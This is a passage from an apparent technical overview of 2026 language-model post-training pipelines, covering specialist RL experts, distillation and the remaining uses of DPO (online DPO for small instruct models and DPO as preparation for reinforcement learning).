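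For MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026), Microsoft trained three specialists with reinforcement learning, combined them by running SFT on their answers, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. Kimi K2.5 went from SFT on text to a single run covering text and images. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Cascade on one domain after another, and added distillation from several domains for its successor. Lambert finds the original cascade interesting but says the field has not accepted it as the state of the art.

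### Where DPO is still used

The main pipelines of MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra have no DPO stage, though the training of an individual specialist model could include one. Their developers handle helpfulness and safety with judge models during reinforcement learning, or with a dedicated teacher. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training one expert for reasoning and agent tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation, then distilling both into one student. This avoids the dispute over order, because neither kind of training had to come first.

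DPO is still used in two roles. One is as the last training stage for small models that answer directly. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes training Instruct models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters with SFT and then online DPO, in which a reward model ranks two answers to each prompt. Mistral found this significantly better than offline DPO for matching human preferences, and particularly useful against answers that never end. Offline pairs written by other models would rarely contain that fault, so they could not train the policy to avoid it.

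DPO's other role is to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, as in Olmo 3 and Thomson. It takes little enough compute to be worth trying even if the benefit is uncertain. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused most of Olmo 3's DPO settings for a research model, but cut the maximum length to about 2,000 tokens. This kept 87 per cent of the answers complete and made training nine times faster, so that each run took five hours on six GPUs. The same limit would not work for a model that reasons at length, because it would cut off most of the answers.
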